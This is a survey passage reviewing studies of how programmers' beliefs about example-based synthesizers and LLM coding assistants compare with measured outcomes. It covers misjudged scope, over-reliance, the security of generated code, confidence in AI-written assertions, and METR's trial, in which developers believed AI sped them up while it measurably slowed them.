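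It fails because SnipPy gives a missing line's variable the value 0 until the line is filled in, so the program has no correct total to carry into the next pass. Suppose the loop adds up 3, 4 and 5, and the user types the correct running totals of 3, 7 and 12. On the second pass, the user is in effect asking for an expression that gets 7 from the number 4 and a running total of 0. `sum + i` does not fit these examples, but this is hard to see because they look right to anyone who knows what the loop should do.

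Two participants' attempts at the palindrome exercise show how much depended on what people did with imperfect code. One got SnipPy to write code that was almost right but worked only for lists of length four. Replacing the 4 with an expression for the list's length would have solved the problem, but the participant instead tried to change the examples and generate the code again, and eventually gave up. The other planned from the start to make this kind of edit. That participant asked SnipPy for code that rotated a string by exactly three characters, then changed the 3 to a variable by hand and put the result in a loop.

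Ferdowsifard and colleagues blame the first outcome on how participants read generated code. Participants checked that the code looked reasonable but did not try to understand the details, and some said that it worked but that they did not fully understand it. This did not lead anyone to a wrong answer, but the researchers say it encouraged an all-or-nothing attitude, in which people either got working code from the synthesizer or gave up on it.

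### Three claims about the gap

Ferdowsifard and colleagues make three claims about the user-synthesizer gap based on these sessions. Overestimating the synthesizer is a much bigger problem than underestimating it. A larger gap makes it harder for programmers to decide how to use the tool. The gap partly narrows as programmers eventually notice their mistakes, but learning this way takes time and may discourage people.

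Participants did not say before a call how likely they thought it was to work, so the researchers had to infer their expectations from what they tried. A failed call is weak evidence of a false belief, because a call can be worth trying even when it will probably fail. Suppose typing an example and waiting for the result takes one minute, and writing the line by hand takes four. A programmer should then try SnipPy whenever it has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. Even someone who understood the tool perfectly could see nearly three quarters of their calls fail, which is about the failure rate on the palindrome exercise.

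Watching people also makes overestimates easier to find than underestimates, because asking for too much produces a failed call, while asking for too little looks like ordinary coding. One participant spent a 20-minute session on the palindrome exercise without using the synthesizer and then gave up. The participant may have underestimated SnipPy, or correctly judged that it could not help with the hard part. The first claim may therefore be partly a result of the method. The worked example in the previous section also suggests that the claim is not true in general, since which error wastes more time depends on how often the user retries and whether she checks the result.

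Ferdowsifard (2024) gives a more balanced retrospective account in his dissertation, *Human-Centered Program Synthesis*. Some users were quickly discouraged and relied on SnipPy too little. Others had early successes and then spent far longer trying to make it solve tasks than they might have needed to do the work themselves. He doesn't say how many users were in each group.

The second claim is plausible but untested, because nobody measured how far any participant's beliefs about SnipPy were from what it could do. Testing the third requires evidence over time, and each participant used SnipPy on only two exercises after a short tutorial. The paper does not report whether failed calls became rarer during a session.

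### Twenty-two novices and the monotonicity belief

Jayagopal, Lubin and Chasins (2022), in *Exploring the Learnability of Program Synthesizers by Novice Programmers*, provide a closer look at what people think while using these tools. They watched 22 students in their second computer science course, who talked through their reasoning as they worked and then answered questions about it. Between them the students used five tools:

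- SnipPy.
- FlashFill.
- Regae, which writes regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) from strings that the pattern should accept or reject.
- Blue-Pencil, which notices repeated edits to code and offers to finish them.
- Copilot, which uses a language model to complete code.

Many students were wrong at first about what kind of specification the tool required. Four of the six who used SnipPy tried to write the program themselves on one task when they should have been giving examples, and four of the six who used Regae tried to type parts of a regular expression. FlashFill caused less trouble because its users give examples by filling in the first cells of a column, which is how they would have started the job anyway.

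Once students understood that they had to supply examples, they often supplied too many. Jayagopal and colleagues attribute this to the belief that a synthesizer always does better with more information, which they call the monotonicity belief. One Regae user gave five redundant examples and got a wrong answer. The student then added ten more, and Regae timed out. Another student kept adding examples for three minutes, until the researcher stepped in. The student explained, "I thought I had to add one for every possible input."

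The belief that more examples help is partly right, which may be why it is so natural. Adding a correct example can never increase the number of wrong programs that fit. But a redundant example rules out no additional programs, and the synthesizer still has to process it. More examples can therefore slow the search or make it fail, even when the program the user wants fits all of them.

Students usually needed to provide a different example or a different kind of information. One gave Regae a large set of correctly labelled strings, but the set missed some edge cases. When the search failed after a few minutes, the student wondered whether each letter of the alphabet needed its own example. Another student added about 15 more examples after a wrong answer, but left out the optional labels that would have marked which parts of the strings to generalize.

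Some of this behaviour came from not knowing how to start the search. Jayagopal and colleagues report this of one student, who had entered twelve examples before asking whether there was a maximum and what to do next. Four of the six Regae users pressed the button to start the search only when the researcher prompted them. Counting examples cannot distinguish a student who believed that more is better from one who had not found the button, but the remarks students made as they worked help to do so.

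### False progress and missed progress

Students also misjudged whether a result had brought them closer to a solution. In one SnipPy session, a student had made initials from a name by first splitting it into words. The next task was to reverse a string, and the student again began by splitting it into words. SnipPy split the string correctly, and the student took this as a sign that the plan was working, although the split did not help to reverse the string. When the next request failed, the student studied that request and overlooked the actual mistake, which was splitting the string.

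With Blue-Pencil, false progress came from the student's own error. The student changed one line to return a whole point when it should have returned only the x-coordinate. Blue-Pencil generalized the edit, the student accepted the suggestion, and the same mistake spread through the rest of the program. The student eventually had to make the right edits by hand.

Others did not use correct or nearly correct results that the tool had found. A student using Regae noticed that one suggested expression was nearly right, since it excluded a double plus sign but still accepted letters. Regae lets users mark the good parts of a candidate and search again, but the student discarded all the results and went back to adding examples. A Copilot user rejected a wrong suggestion and tried renaming a function to get a better one, while a side panel was already showing two correct solutions.

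When Blue-Pencil had a suggestion, it showed a small light bulb beside the code, but students often ignored the bulb. Two of them were struggling with an edit that Blue-Pencil would have made correctly if they had clicked it. One student said the bulb seemed to pop up randomly, and another did not know when to click it because they did not know how it could help.

Experience with other tools can also lead people to under-rely on a synthesizer. The student who had missed Copilot's correct solutions did not open its panel until the last task, saying that the editor's other helper features had never shown anything useful. Such a belief would not have shown up in the SnipPy study, because a participant who never opens a panel makes no failed calls.

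### What a failure can teach

Jayagopal and colleagues conclude that students invented theories about what the synthesizer needed, and kept the wrong ones when it failed without explanation. This finding and the claim that the gap between belief and capability corrects itself can both be true, because trial and error corrects a belief only if users can learn something about that belief from the error.

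SnipPy could fail because the examples were invalid, the search ran out of time, or its language lacked the necessary parts. According to Ferdowsifard, it had no meaningful way to show the user which. Most example-based synthesizers also rely on the user to avoid contradictory examples. Katz and Peleg explain that if someone accidentally gives the same input two different outputs, the search usually just times out. So a typing error, a slow search and an impossible request can all produce the same message. A user who cannot tell them apart may keep changing the examples for a task the tool can never do, or give up on one that needed a single correction.

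In one case, a student asked SnipPy to reverse "Augusta Ada King", and it failed. The student changed only the name, to "John Doe", and it worked. When the student asked why, Jayagopal and colleagues did not know either. A user could easily conclude from this that SnipPy cannot handle long names or middle names, and would see nothing on the screen to correct that belief.

Failures that showed people a wrong program sometimes taught them more. Two Regae users saw that the suggested expressions still accepted letters, even though they had given an example to forbid this, and began to use the labels they had previously left out. Jayagopal and colleagues also observed that students' specifications generally improved over the session. But the student who added 15 examples had also seen a wrong program, and drew the wrong lesson from it.

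Making a synthesizer more capable does not remove the problem. Ferdowsifard and his colleagues followed SnipPy with LooPy, which can handle the loops that had caused many failures, and tried it with five programmers. Three of them still wanted to better understand why it sometimes failed.

These sessions suggest a narrower version of the self-correction claim. Users can learn fairly quickly from a wrong result they can inspect, but a bare failure message may not change their theory of how the tool works. No study here followed people long enough to show whether the remaining mistakes disappear after a month of regular use.

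### Who reads the generated code

The two studies differ on how carefully people read synthesized code. SnipPy's experienced programmers mostly checked that the code looked reasonable, while the novices investigated it in nearly all cases. One novice found an error in a SnipPy program by tracing an example through it aloud. Another searched for counterexamples to a regular expression before accepting it, and three Copilot users each spent at least a minute going through the code. Unlike the programmer with the length-four code, two of those three accepted code they knew was incomplete and repaired it themselves.

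The tools alone cannot explain the difference, because some of the careful novices were using SnipPy. Jayagopal and colleagues suggest that students examine synthesized code more closely because they trust it less than a teacher's solution, but they did not measure trust or give anyone a teacher's solution to compare. The setting may explain the novices' care just as well. They had to talk through their thinking, which makes it awkward to accept code without comment, and they were students who may have wanted to learn from it. One saw her first list comprehension in synthesized code and correctly worked out what it did.

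The SnipPy programmers had sample inputs for every exercise and a display of each variable's value, so they could check the output without reading the code. Ferdowsifard and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged them from reading it.

It is also unclear whether more reading would have made the programmers' beliefs more accurate. Le and colleagues observed that even users who could program did not gain enough confidence in a synthesized program by inspecting it. In the SnipPy study, skipping the details led to no wrong answers, but it left people unable to fix code that was nearly right. Reading seems to have mattered less for deciding whether to accept code than for knowing what to do after rejecting it.

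### Low success rates and low ratings

Two further studies show why users' beliefs can't be inferred from the number of failed calls or from users' opinions. For *Maniposynth*, Hempel and Chugh (2022) hired two professional programmers to try a visual environment for the language OCaml in three two-hour sessions each. The environment included a synthesizer that could fill gaps in a program from examples of what the program should return. The programmers called it 96 times over 14 exercises. It returned nothing in 40% of the calls. They rejected the whole result in 44% and accepted at least part of it in 16%.

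The programmers did not seem to be under any illusion about the synthesizer, although this could be a serious case of overestimation by the reasoning applied to SnipPy's failed calls. Hempel and Chugh report that they liked the successes enough not to mind the failures much, and one of them enjoyed toying with the synthesizer. Examples also took little effort to provide, which the two programmers rated 2 and 4 on a scale of laboriousness from 1 to 10. And they were being paid to explore a new tool, which is a good reason to make calls that would not be worthwhile at work.

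The 16% also combines results from two versions of the synthesizer, so it is not a stable estimate of what the tool could do. Between the second and third sessions, Hempel and Chugh improved the synthesizer by adding a statistical model that made it try more likely programs first.

When synthesis failed without explanation, one of the programmers found it hard to tell whether the problem was badly posed or the tool needed more information. But they also found that trying to supply more information was a good way to discover mistakes in their own understanding of the problem. A failed call can therefore be useful even if the user learns nothing about the synthesizer from it.

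In *Programming by Example*, Santolucito, Goldman and colleagues (2018) compared StriSynth, which writes file-handling scripts from examples, with the scripting language PowerShell. They asked 27 IT professionals to do the same three tasks with each: extract file names from a listing, move image files to a folder, and print the PDFs from a list of mixed files. About half started with each tool. The researchers called the tools StriSynthA and StriSynthB to keep participants from favouring a familiar name or trying to please them.

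Participants were faster with StriSynth overall, and the difference was statistically significant for moving files and for printing. Yet they rated PowerShell as more helpful on all three tasks, most clearly for moving files.

One explanation is that participants misjudged how long they had taken. They rated the tools before learning their times, and may have wrongly thought PowerShell was quicker than the synthesizer. But the questionnaire did not define "helpful" or ask participants what they meant by it, and someone might reasonably prefer a language with familiar variables and loops to a tool that finishes three small tasks sooner. The tools had disguised names to hide which was the researchers' own, but 17 participants reported some experience with PowerShell and may well have recognized it. Santolucito and colleagues say that a follow-up study would have to find out whether people misperceived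 the speed or cared about something else. Asking participants which tool had been faster would have helped answer this.

Opinions and times differed in the opposite direction with SnipPy. Participants took longer on average with it on the easy exercises, but when asked whether they would like to have it available, they gave an average of 4.38 out of 5. That score may be inflated, since one of the researchers was present during the survey and the statements were worded in SnipPy's favour. It may also be reasonable, since a programmer can want a tool available for the occasional forgotten piece of syntax without thinking that it speeds up everything.

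### How far observation can go

Watching people use synthesizers is a good way to discover mistakes that a survey designer would be unlikely to ask about, such as students giving a synthesizer many redundant examples or taking the success of a useless step as proof that they were on the right track. One clear case is enough to establish that a mistake happens, and the user's commentary can suggest why.

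Seven participants used SnipPy on the palindrome exercise, and one of them abandoned code that needed only a small repair. Seven people are too few to establish how often this happens. Even if they had been a random sample of programmers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share who would do this runs from under 1% to 58%. They were volunteers working on exercises the researchers chose, which adds uncertainty the interval leaves out.

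These sessions are also better suited to studying how people use a synthesizer than whether they would choose to use one. The IT professionals had to complete their tasks with StriSynth, and the novices used the tools the researchers assigned. The SnipPy participants could ignore the synthesizer, but they had just watched a video about it and could not search the web while it was available. At work, a programmer who underestimates a synthesizer may never install it and so never appear in such a study. These studies came closest to observing that choice in DeSynt's first task, where half of those who had the tool did not use it.

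Researchers could directly measure the gap between what participants expect and what the synthesizer does by asking before each call how likely it is to succeed, then comparing the answers with the results. This would distinguish programmers who expect a call to work from those who doubt it will but think it worth a minute to try. The question might also change behaviour, since people who have to estimate the odds may think harder before trying.

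## Laboratory studies of code generation by language models

A synthesizer that works from examples usually returns nothing when it cannot do a task, whereas a language model returns code for almost any request, and the code usually looks as if a competent programmer wrote it. Most of the early experiments used Copilot, which then ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) cites a benchmark on which Codex solved 29% of the tasks with one attempt at each. The failed attempts also produced code, with no message marking it as wrong.

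Language models changed which mistake a user was likely to make. SnipPy's users mostly misjudged its scope, asking for loops it could not write, but an empty result at least showed them that the request had failed. Users of a language model can find out whether a task is within its scope only by checking that the code is right.

A model's confidence in its code is a poor substitute for checking it. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) finds that models that write correct code more often are not necessarily better at assigning low confidence to their wrong code. In one example, a model returned wrong code even though the prompt explicitly allowed it to decline the task.

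### Popular, but no faster

Vaithilingam and colleagues gave 24 programmers, all but one of them students, two of three short Python tasks: deleting two columns from a data file, collecting the links on a web page, and plotting sales figures. Each participant had Copilot for one task and Intellisense for the other. Intellisense is the editor's ordinary completion feature, which lists valid next words. Participants had 20 minutes per task and could search the web.

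Afterwards, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, and 23 called it more helpful. But they failed five tasks with Copilot and two with Intellisense. The tasks they finished took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense. Neither difference was statistically significant. The averages leave out unfinished tasks, and if each of those is counted as 20 minutes, the averages are almost equal.

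Many participants liked having a starting point and not having to search the web. These are good reasons to want a tool even if it saves no time, so preferring Copilot does not show that they misjudged it. Only ten said they felt more confident about Copilot's code than about Intellisense's suggestions. Seven said that Copilot could save time, and field trials have since compared estimates of this kind with measured times.

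Wrong code from Copilot caused three of the five failures. In these cases the participants made a clearer mistake: they saw that the code was wrong but underestimated how long it would take to fix. One had accepted a regular expression for finding links, a method that is very hard to get right for this job. The participant spent the 20 minutes trying to fix it and overlooked the better solution of using a library that parses web pages.

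In the model above, a programmer who finds an error discards the code and does the task by hand. Seven participants said they would do this. Twelve instead tried to repair the code, which makes sense only if repairing it is faster than starting over. That is hard to judge for code one did not write, and twelve participants said Copilot's code was hard to understand or change. A programmer may therefore spend too long on a repair or, like the SnipPy user, mistakenly abandon a nearly correct program.

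Vaithilingam and colleagues also saw eight instances of over-reliance. One participant accepted code, saying, "I guess I will take its word." Another did not know what the code did and planned to work it out later. Some participants who put off checking the code later found errors and spent a long time debugging.

Any current model can do all three tasks, so the failure counts are out of date. When a model gets a harder task wrong, programmers still have to choose between repairing the code and discarding it.

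### Checking expected and unexpected code

How well people check generated code depends partly on whether they already know what it should look like. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use the Codex version of Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each, on tasks that included parts of a chat program and a string puzzle. They distinguish acceleration, in which the programmer knows what to write next and uses Copilot to type it, from exploration, in which the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find a way. Participants spent 105 minutes in total on acceleration and 249 on exploration.

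During acceleration, participants checked suggestions against what they already had in mind, such as an expected function name or the right kind of loop. They decided quickly, and one participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. This kind of check takes little effort because the programmer has already done most of the thinking, but it can miss details. One participant noticed that Copilot had suggested a function name so close to the real one that they might have missed the difference.

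During exploration, people had no such picture to compare suggestions with. They read them line by line, looked up documentation and ran the code. But running the code took up a smaller share of their checking time than during acceleration, partly because exploratory code was often too incomplete to run.

Some checks were weaker than the participants seemed to think. Copilot could show up to ten alternative suggestions, and people took a function call that appeared in several of them as a sign that Copilot was confident. One participant felt "pretty confident" about a call to an unfamiliar networking library for this reason. But all the suggestions come from the same model and prompt, so they can contain the same mistake. Another participant relied on the programming language's type checker for one task and never ran the code. A type checker would reject code that puts a number where a name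 should be, but not code that returns the initials in the wrong order.

People may also wait for a sign of trouble before they check the results, but plausible code often gives none. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional data analysts who first checked what the tool had done, then checked whether the results made sense once something looked wrong.

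Barke and colleagues use the term "user-synthesizer gap" to describe the experiences of two participants. One kept trying to get Copilot to do the whole task, made less progress on it than anyone else, and later admitted to having been "a little too reliant". The other accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. This participant could not find the fault and spent a long time adding unrelated code.

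Three of the nine participants who had used Copilot before had since switched it off, saying it distracted them. This may have been a sound decision, because reading an unwanted suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it.

### Beginners

Beginners rarely have a clear idea of the code they need. In *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) observed 19 students near the end of their first programming course in April 2022. None had used Copilot before. They had 30 minutes to write a program that counts the mines around each square of a Minesweeper board.

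Thirteen students accepted a suggestion and then deleted it unchanged at least once. Prather and colleagues take this as a sign that the students accepted code without reviewing it carefully. The students could also have accepted suggestions in order to read them, since a suggestion can be inserted with a keypress and easily deleted. That explanation fits less well with a pattern the researchers call "drifting", in which some students accepted a wrong suggestion, adapted it, deleted it and moved on to the next, getting no closer to a solution.

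One student accepted several of Copilot's suggestions and acted as though it would also check the program for correctness. The course's homework system did check programs, so the student may have expected Copilot to do the same.

According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that non-experts struggle to steer code generation through prompts.

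A later study, *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), tracked the eye movements of 21 students in an introductory programming course as they worked with access to both Copilot and ChatGPT. They had used such tools since the first day of class, and their teacher had often pointed out the tools' wrong answers. The students had to write a program that reads a series of numbers and reports whether more are positive or negative. Twenty finished within the 35-minute limit, some in as little as five minutes.

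The students who did well used the tools to produce code they already intended to write and ignored bad suggestions. Many of those who struggled thought they had done better than they had, which Prather and colleagues call an "illusion of competence".

Nearly all of these students had a working program, so they were right that the code worked, but those who struggled overrated their own part in it. Such a student may give the tool a harder task next time, believing they could spot an error.

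The study does not show that AI caused the illusion, because it had no group working without AI and compared its results with an earlier study of 31 students on the same problem. Research done before these tools existed also found that beginners could get a false sense of progress. Students with lower grades tended to have more of the difficulties that the researchers attribute to AI, and they might have struggled with any tool.

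Students who learn to program with a language model can still learn to read code. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes*, Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues (2025) evaluated a large introductory programming course built around Copilot. On exam questions about tracing and explaining code, its students scored close to international averages from before such tools existed. However, the course explicitly taught students to read and test code, which those who learn Copilot on their own may never practise.

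### Security and the belief in it

Security is a demanding test of people's ability to judge code, because insecure code can do everything its user asked for. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) analysed how 47 people, mostly students, handled five short tasks with security risks. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant running on codex-davinci-002, a version of Codex, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The researchers judged the following shares of answers to be secure.

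| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assistant's code for the database task often pasted the user's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker run their own commands. Among participants who had the assistant, 36% submitted code with this flaw, compared with 7% of those who worked without the assistant.

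The evidence for an overall effect is weaker than the abstract's "significantly less secure" suggests. With only 14 people in the control group, each person changes the group's percentages by 7 points. Perry and colleagues found significant differences in particular mistakes on single tasks. But after they controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, and corrected for multiple tests, the assistant's effect was not significant on any one task. Across all five tasks, the assistant is estimated to have roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056), with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 70% to no effect.

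On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those with the assistant, participants who gave secure answers trusted it less than those who gave insecure ones. On the signing task, the average trust rating was 1.0 for participants with secure answers and 3.5 for those with insecure answers, but only one of the 33 gave a secure answer, so the 1.0 is a single person's rating.

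Some participants tested whether their code worked, but not whether it was secure. One wrote tests for the assistant's message-signing code and submitted the code after the tests passed. It signed messages correctly but was insecure.

The C task was the only one where Perry and colleagues saw no sign of overall harm from the assistant, although participants who used it made more errors with very large numbers. The assistant also failed most visibly on this task, often answering in JavaScript or Go instead of C. The researchers found that nobody copied its output directly. One task is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that people are more careful when a tool's failures are obvious.

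Another experiment in C also found little harm. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write the functions for a shopping list over two weeks. Some students used code-cushman-001, another version of Codex. Critical security bugs were at most 10% more common with the assistant. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that language models introduce no new security risks, but their result does not rule out a small increase. Students with the assistant wrote 63% of their bugs themselves and accepted 36% from its suggestions.

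Reviews of later work disagree about the effect on security. *HiLDe* (2025) cites related studies as confirming that programmers with language models often wrote less secure code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Asare and colleagues with 25 participants, in which Copilot improved security on the harder problem and made no significant difference on the simpler one.

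The tools have also changed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. The rates that Perry and colleagues measured with Codex are therefore weak evidence about current models.

Mousavi and colleagues ran an experiment with 44 professional developers and a version of Copilot based on GPT-4o. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. The researchers told everyone that they would assess security.

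Copilot helped people produce working programs. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with it, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes. But nobody in either condition wrote fully secure code. On the connection task, for example, every developer left out the check that the server's certificate belongs to the intended server.

After each task, the developers rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. Three of 44 disagreed after using Copilot, compared with 8 of 44 after working without it. The difference was not significant, and Copilot may not have caused it, since over half the Gmail programs written without Copilot did not work, which is a good reason to doubt their security.

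Most of these professionals did not recognize that their code was insecure, whether or not they had an AI tool. Programmers can therefore overrate the security of their code without an assistant, though the experiment by Perry and colleagues suggests that using an assistant can make this worse. Because no one wrote fully secure code, the study could not test whether confidence was higher when the code was better.

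The developers also underused Copilot. Only two deliberately raised security in their prompts. One asked for a security review, received several recommendations and did not change the code. Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed outdated encryption, and 42% of the missing certificate checks. But on the Gmail task, it did not mention three of the flaws that every program had. Asking for a review would have helped, but a review that found no problems would not have shown that the code was secure.

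One explanation for the lack of security prompts is that people think about security later when they use an assistant. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed and observed 15 professional engineers, and reports that they appeared to shift from considering security while writing code to considering it during review. How long an engineer had worked before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how secure their work was.

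### Confidence in right and wrong judgements

To find out whether people's confidence follows their accuracy, researchers have to show them both right and wrong items. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, did this with 86 Python programmers, using assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that programmers review short assertions about what a program should do, so that they have less generated code to read.

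Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written about its result, and had to say whether the assertion was correct. One function returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. An incorrect assertion for it looks reasonable but expects the result to keep repeated elements from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the assertion rejects it.

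Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which means they approved about half of the incorrect assertions. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it was a poor indicator of where they were likely to be mistaken. The results do not show how overconfident they were, because the confidence scale does not translate into a probability.

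Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, but these comments did not improve accuracy overall. Poor comments led to less accurate judgements than good ones, yet they raised average confidence from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25. In a follow-up study, ten developers talked through their reasoning. They often compared an assertion piece by piece with the function's description, which may be why they missed logical errors in assertions that contained all the right elements.

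This study is the most direct laboratory evidence here on whether confidence follows correctness, but it covers assertions, not whole programs. Participants also judged the assertions in an online survey, whereas at work they could have run them on test cases. The models' age matters less than in the other studies, because the researchers tested people's judgement on equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions.

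A better model would make fewer errors, but a reviewer who judged its assertions as before would then improve the results little. Suppose 90% of a model's assertions are correct, and a reviewer approves 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. About 93% of the assertions she approves will be correct, compared with 90% if she had approved everything. She will also reject 28% of all assertions, and about five out of six of those will be correct.

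## Randomized trials that compare estimated with measured time savings

A programmer who finishes a task with a synthesizer doesn't learn how long it would have taken by hand, so she has to guess how much time the tool saved. Whether she likes the tool is a poor guide, since most participants in the early Copilot experiment preferred it but did not work measurably faster. Researchers can measure the time saved by randomly choosing which tasks a programmer may do with AI. A few such trials have also recorded how much time participants thought they had saved.

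### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the most detailed of these trials for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task.

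The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On the 136 tasks where AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. They logged their active working time on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. After the study, each developer gave a single estimate of how AI had affected their time overall.

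Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including F adjusts for task difficulty. The percentage change in time is e<sup>β</sup> − 1.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
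| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured increase in completion time is 2% to 39%, but the gap between the believed and measured effects is much larger than that uncertainty. Inaccurate time logs probably don't explain the gap, because on the tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the logs showed 24%.

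Developers could log their own times and still miss a slowdown because no one developer had enough tasks to detect it. Their forecasts for a task without AI averaged about 110 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 70. A typical developer did eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without. If actual times varied as much as the forecasts, the difference between a developer's two averages would have a standard error of about 36 minutes. A 20% saving and a 19% increase are 43 minutes apart, so a developer could barely have distinguished them using their own records. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports that the researchers' estimate of that participant's speedup ranged from −200% to 40%.

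### What the developers misjudged

The developers misjudged how much time AI saves once the time spent on prompting, checking and repairs is counted. They forecast only times, so the trial does not show what they believed about the AI's chance of success on each task.

The earlier cost model shows why the chance of success can't be worked out from forecast and measured times. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and writing the prompt takes 3. One developer correctly believes that the tool succeeds 40% of the time, but expects checking to take 2 minutes when it takes 15. She will forecast a saving of 23% and take 20% longer than by hand. Another correctly expects checking to take 6 minutes, but believes the tool succeeds 54% of the time when the true rate is 11%. She will forecast a saving of 24% and take 19% longer. METR's trial would have recorded almost the same error for both, although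 the first developer needs to learn how long her checking takes and the second how often the tool succeeds.

The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when AI was allowed. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. Developers also wrote prompts, and their screens were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. These figures come from only 44 recordings with AI allowed, and the researchers labelled the shorter recordings first.

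Failed attempts took time too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting all the changes and doing it by hand. Developers can also lose more time than the AI takes to respond. The participant quoted above often looked at social media while a prompt ran and stayed there long after it finished, though much less during the study.

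Developers were free not to use AI, so those who wanted to work fast and judged the tool correctly should not have been slower on average when it was allowed. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown, because it may have led developers to use AI where it did not help. This is an inference, since the trial did not vary what developers believed. Several developers also said that taking part in the trial had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive.

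Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A preference for easier work would justify using a slower tool, but would not by itself explain why developers thought it was faster.

People who overestimate how much time AI saves them may be mistaking saved effort for saved time. Two closely related papers, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) and *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), compared one group's predictions with another group's times on everyday tasks such as editing and summarizing text. People predicted that AI would speed up 18 tasks, but it significantly sped up only three. AI saved an average of 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. The tasks did not involve programming, and the participants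 were members of the general public.

Using AI does not seem to make people worse at judging every aspect of their work. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had students program with and without AI and rate six aspects of their workload. Physical demand was the only aspect whose rating was related to measured performance when students worked without AI but not when they worked with it.

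### Forecasts for individual tasks

The developers were wrong about the average effect of AI, but they had some idea of where it would help. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by the share of time developers had forecast AI would save. AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least 33%. It slowed them down in the middle group, and slowed them down most in the group where they had expected the least benefit.

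In Lee and See's terms, the developers' trust had some resolution, because it varied with real differences between tasks, but it was too high overall. A developer with such beliefs could do better by using AI only where she expects a large saving. But the groups were small, and the researchers warn that the trial had too few tasks for firm conclusions about parts of the data.

AI also seemed to slow developers down more on tasks they knew well. This fits the developers' comments that AI helped with unfamiliar tools but lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. The same AI tools could have saved time for someone starting a new project or working in an unfamiliar one.

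### Other trials that recorded beliefs

Users do not always overestimate the time saved. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript, with higher pay for finishing sooner. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, could use Copilot. Among the 35 in each group who finished and completed the survey, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%.

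Participants who had used Copilot estimated an average gain of 35%, which Peng and colleagues call an underestimate. They are probably right, but the 95% confidence interval for the measured time reduction, 21% to 89%, includes 35%. The researchers worked at Microsoft, MIT and GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes Copilot.

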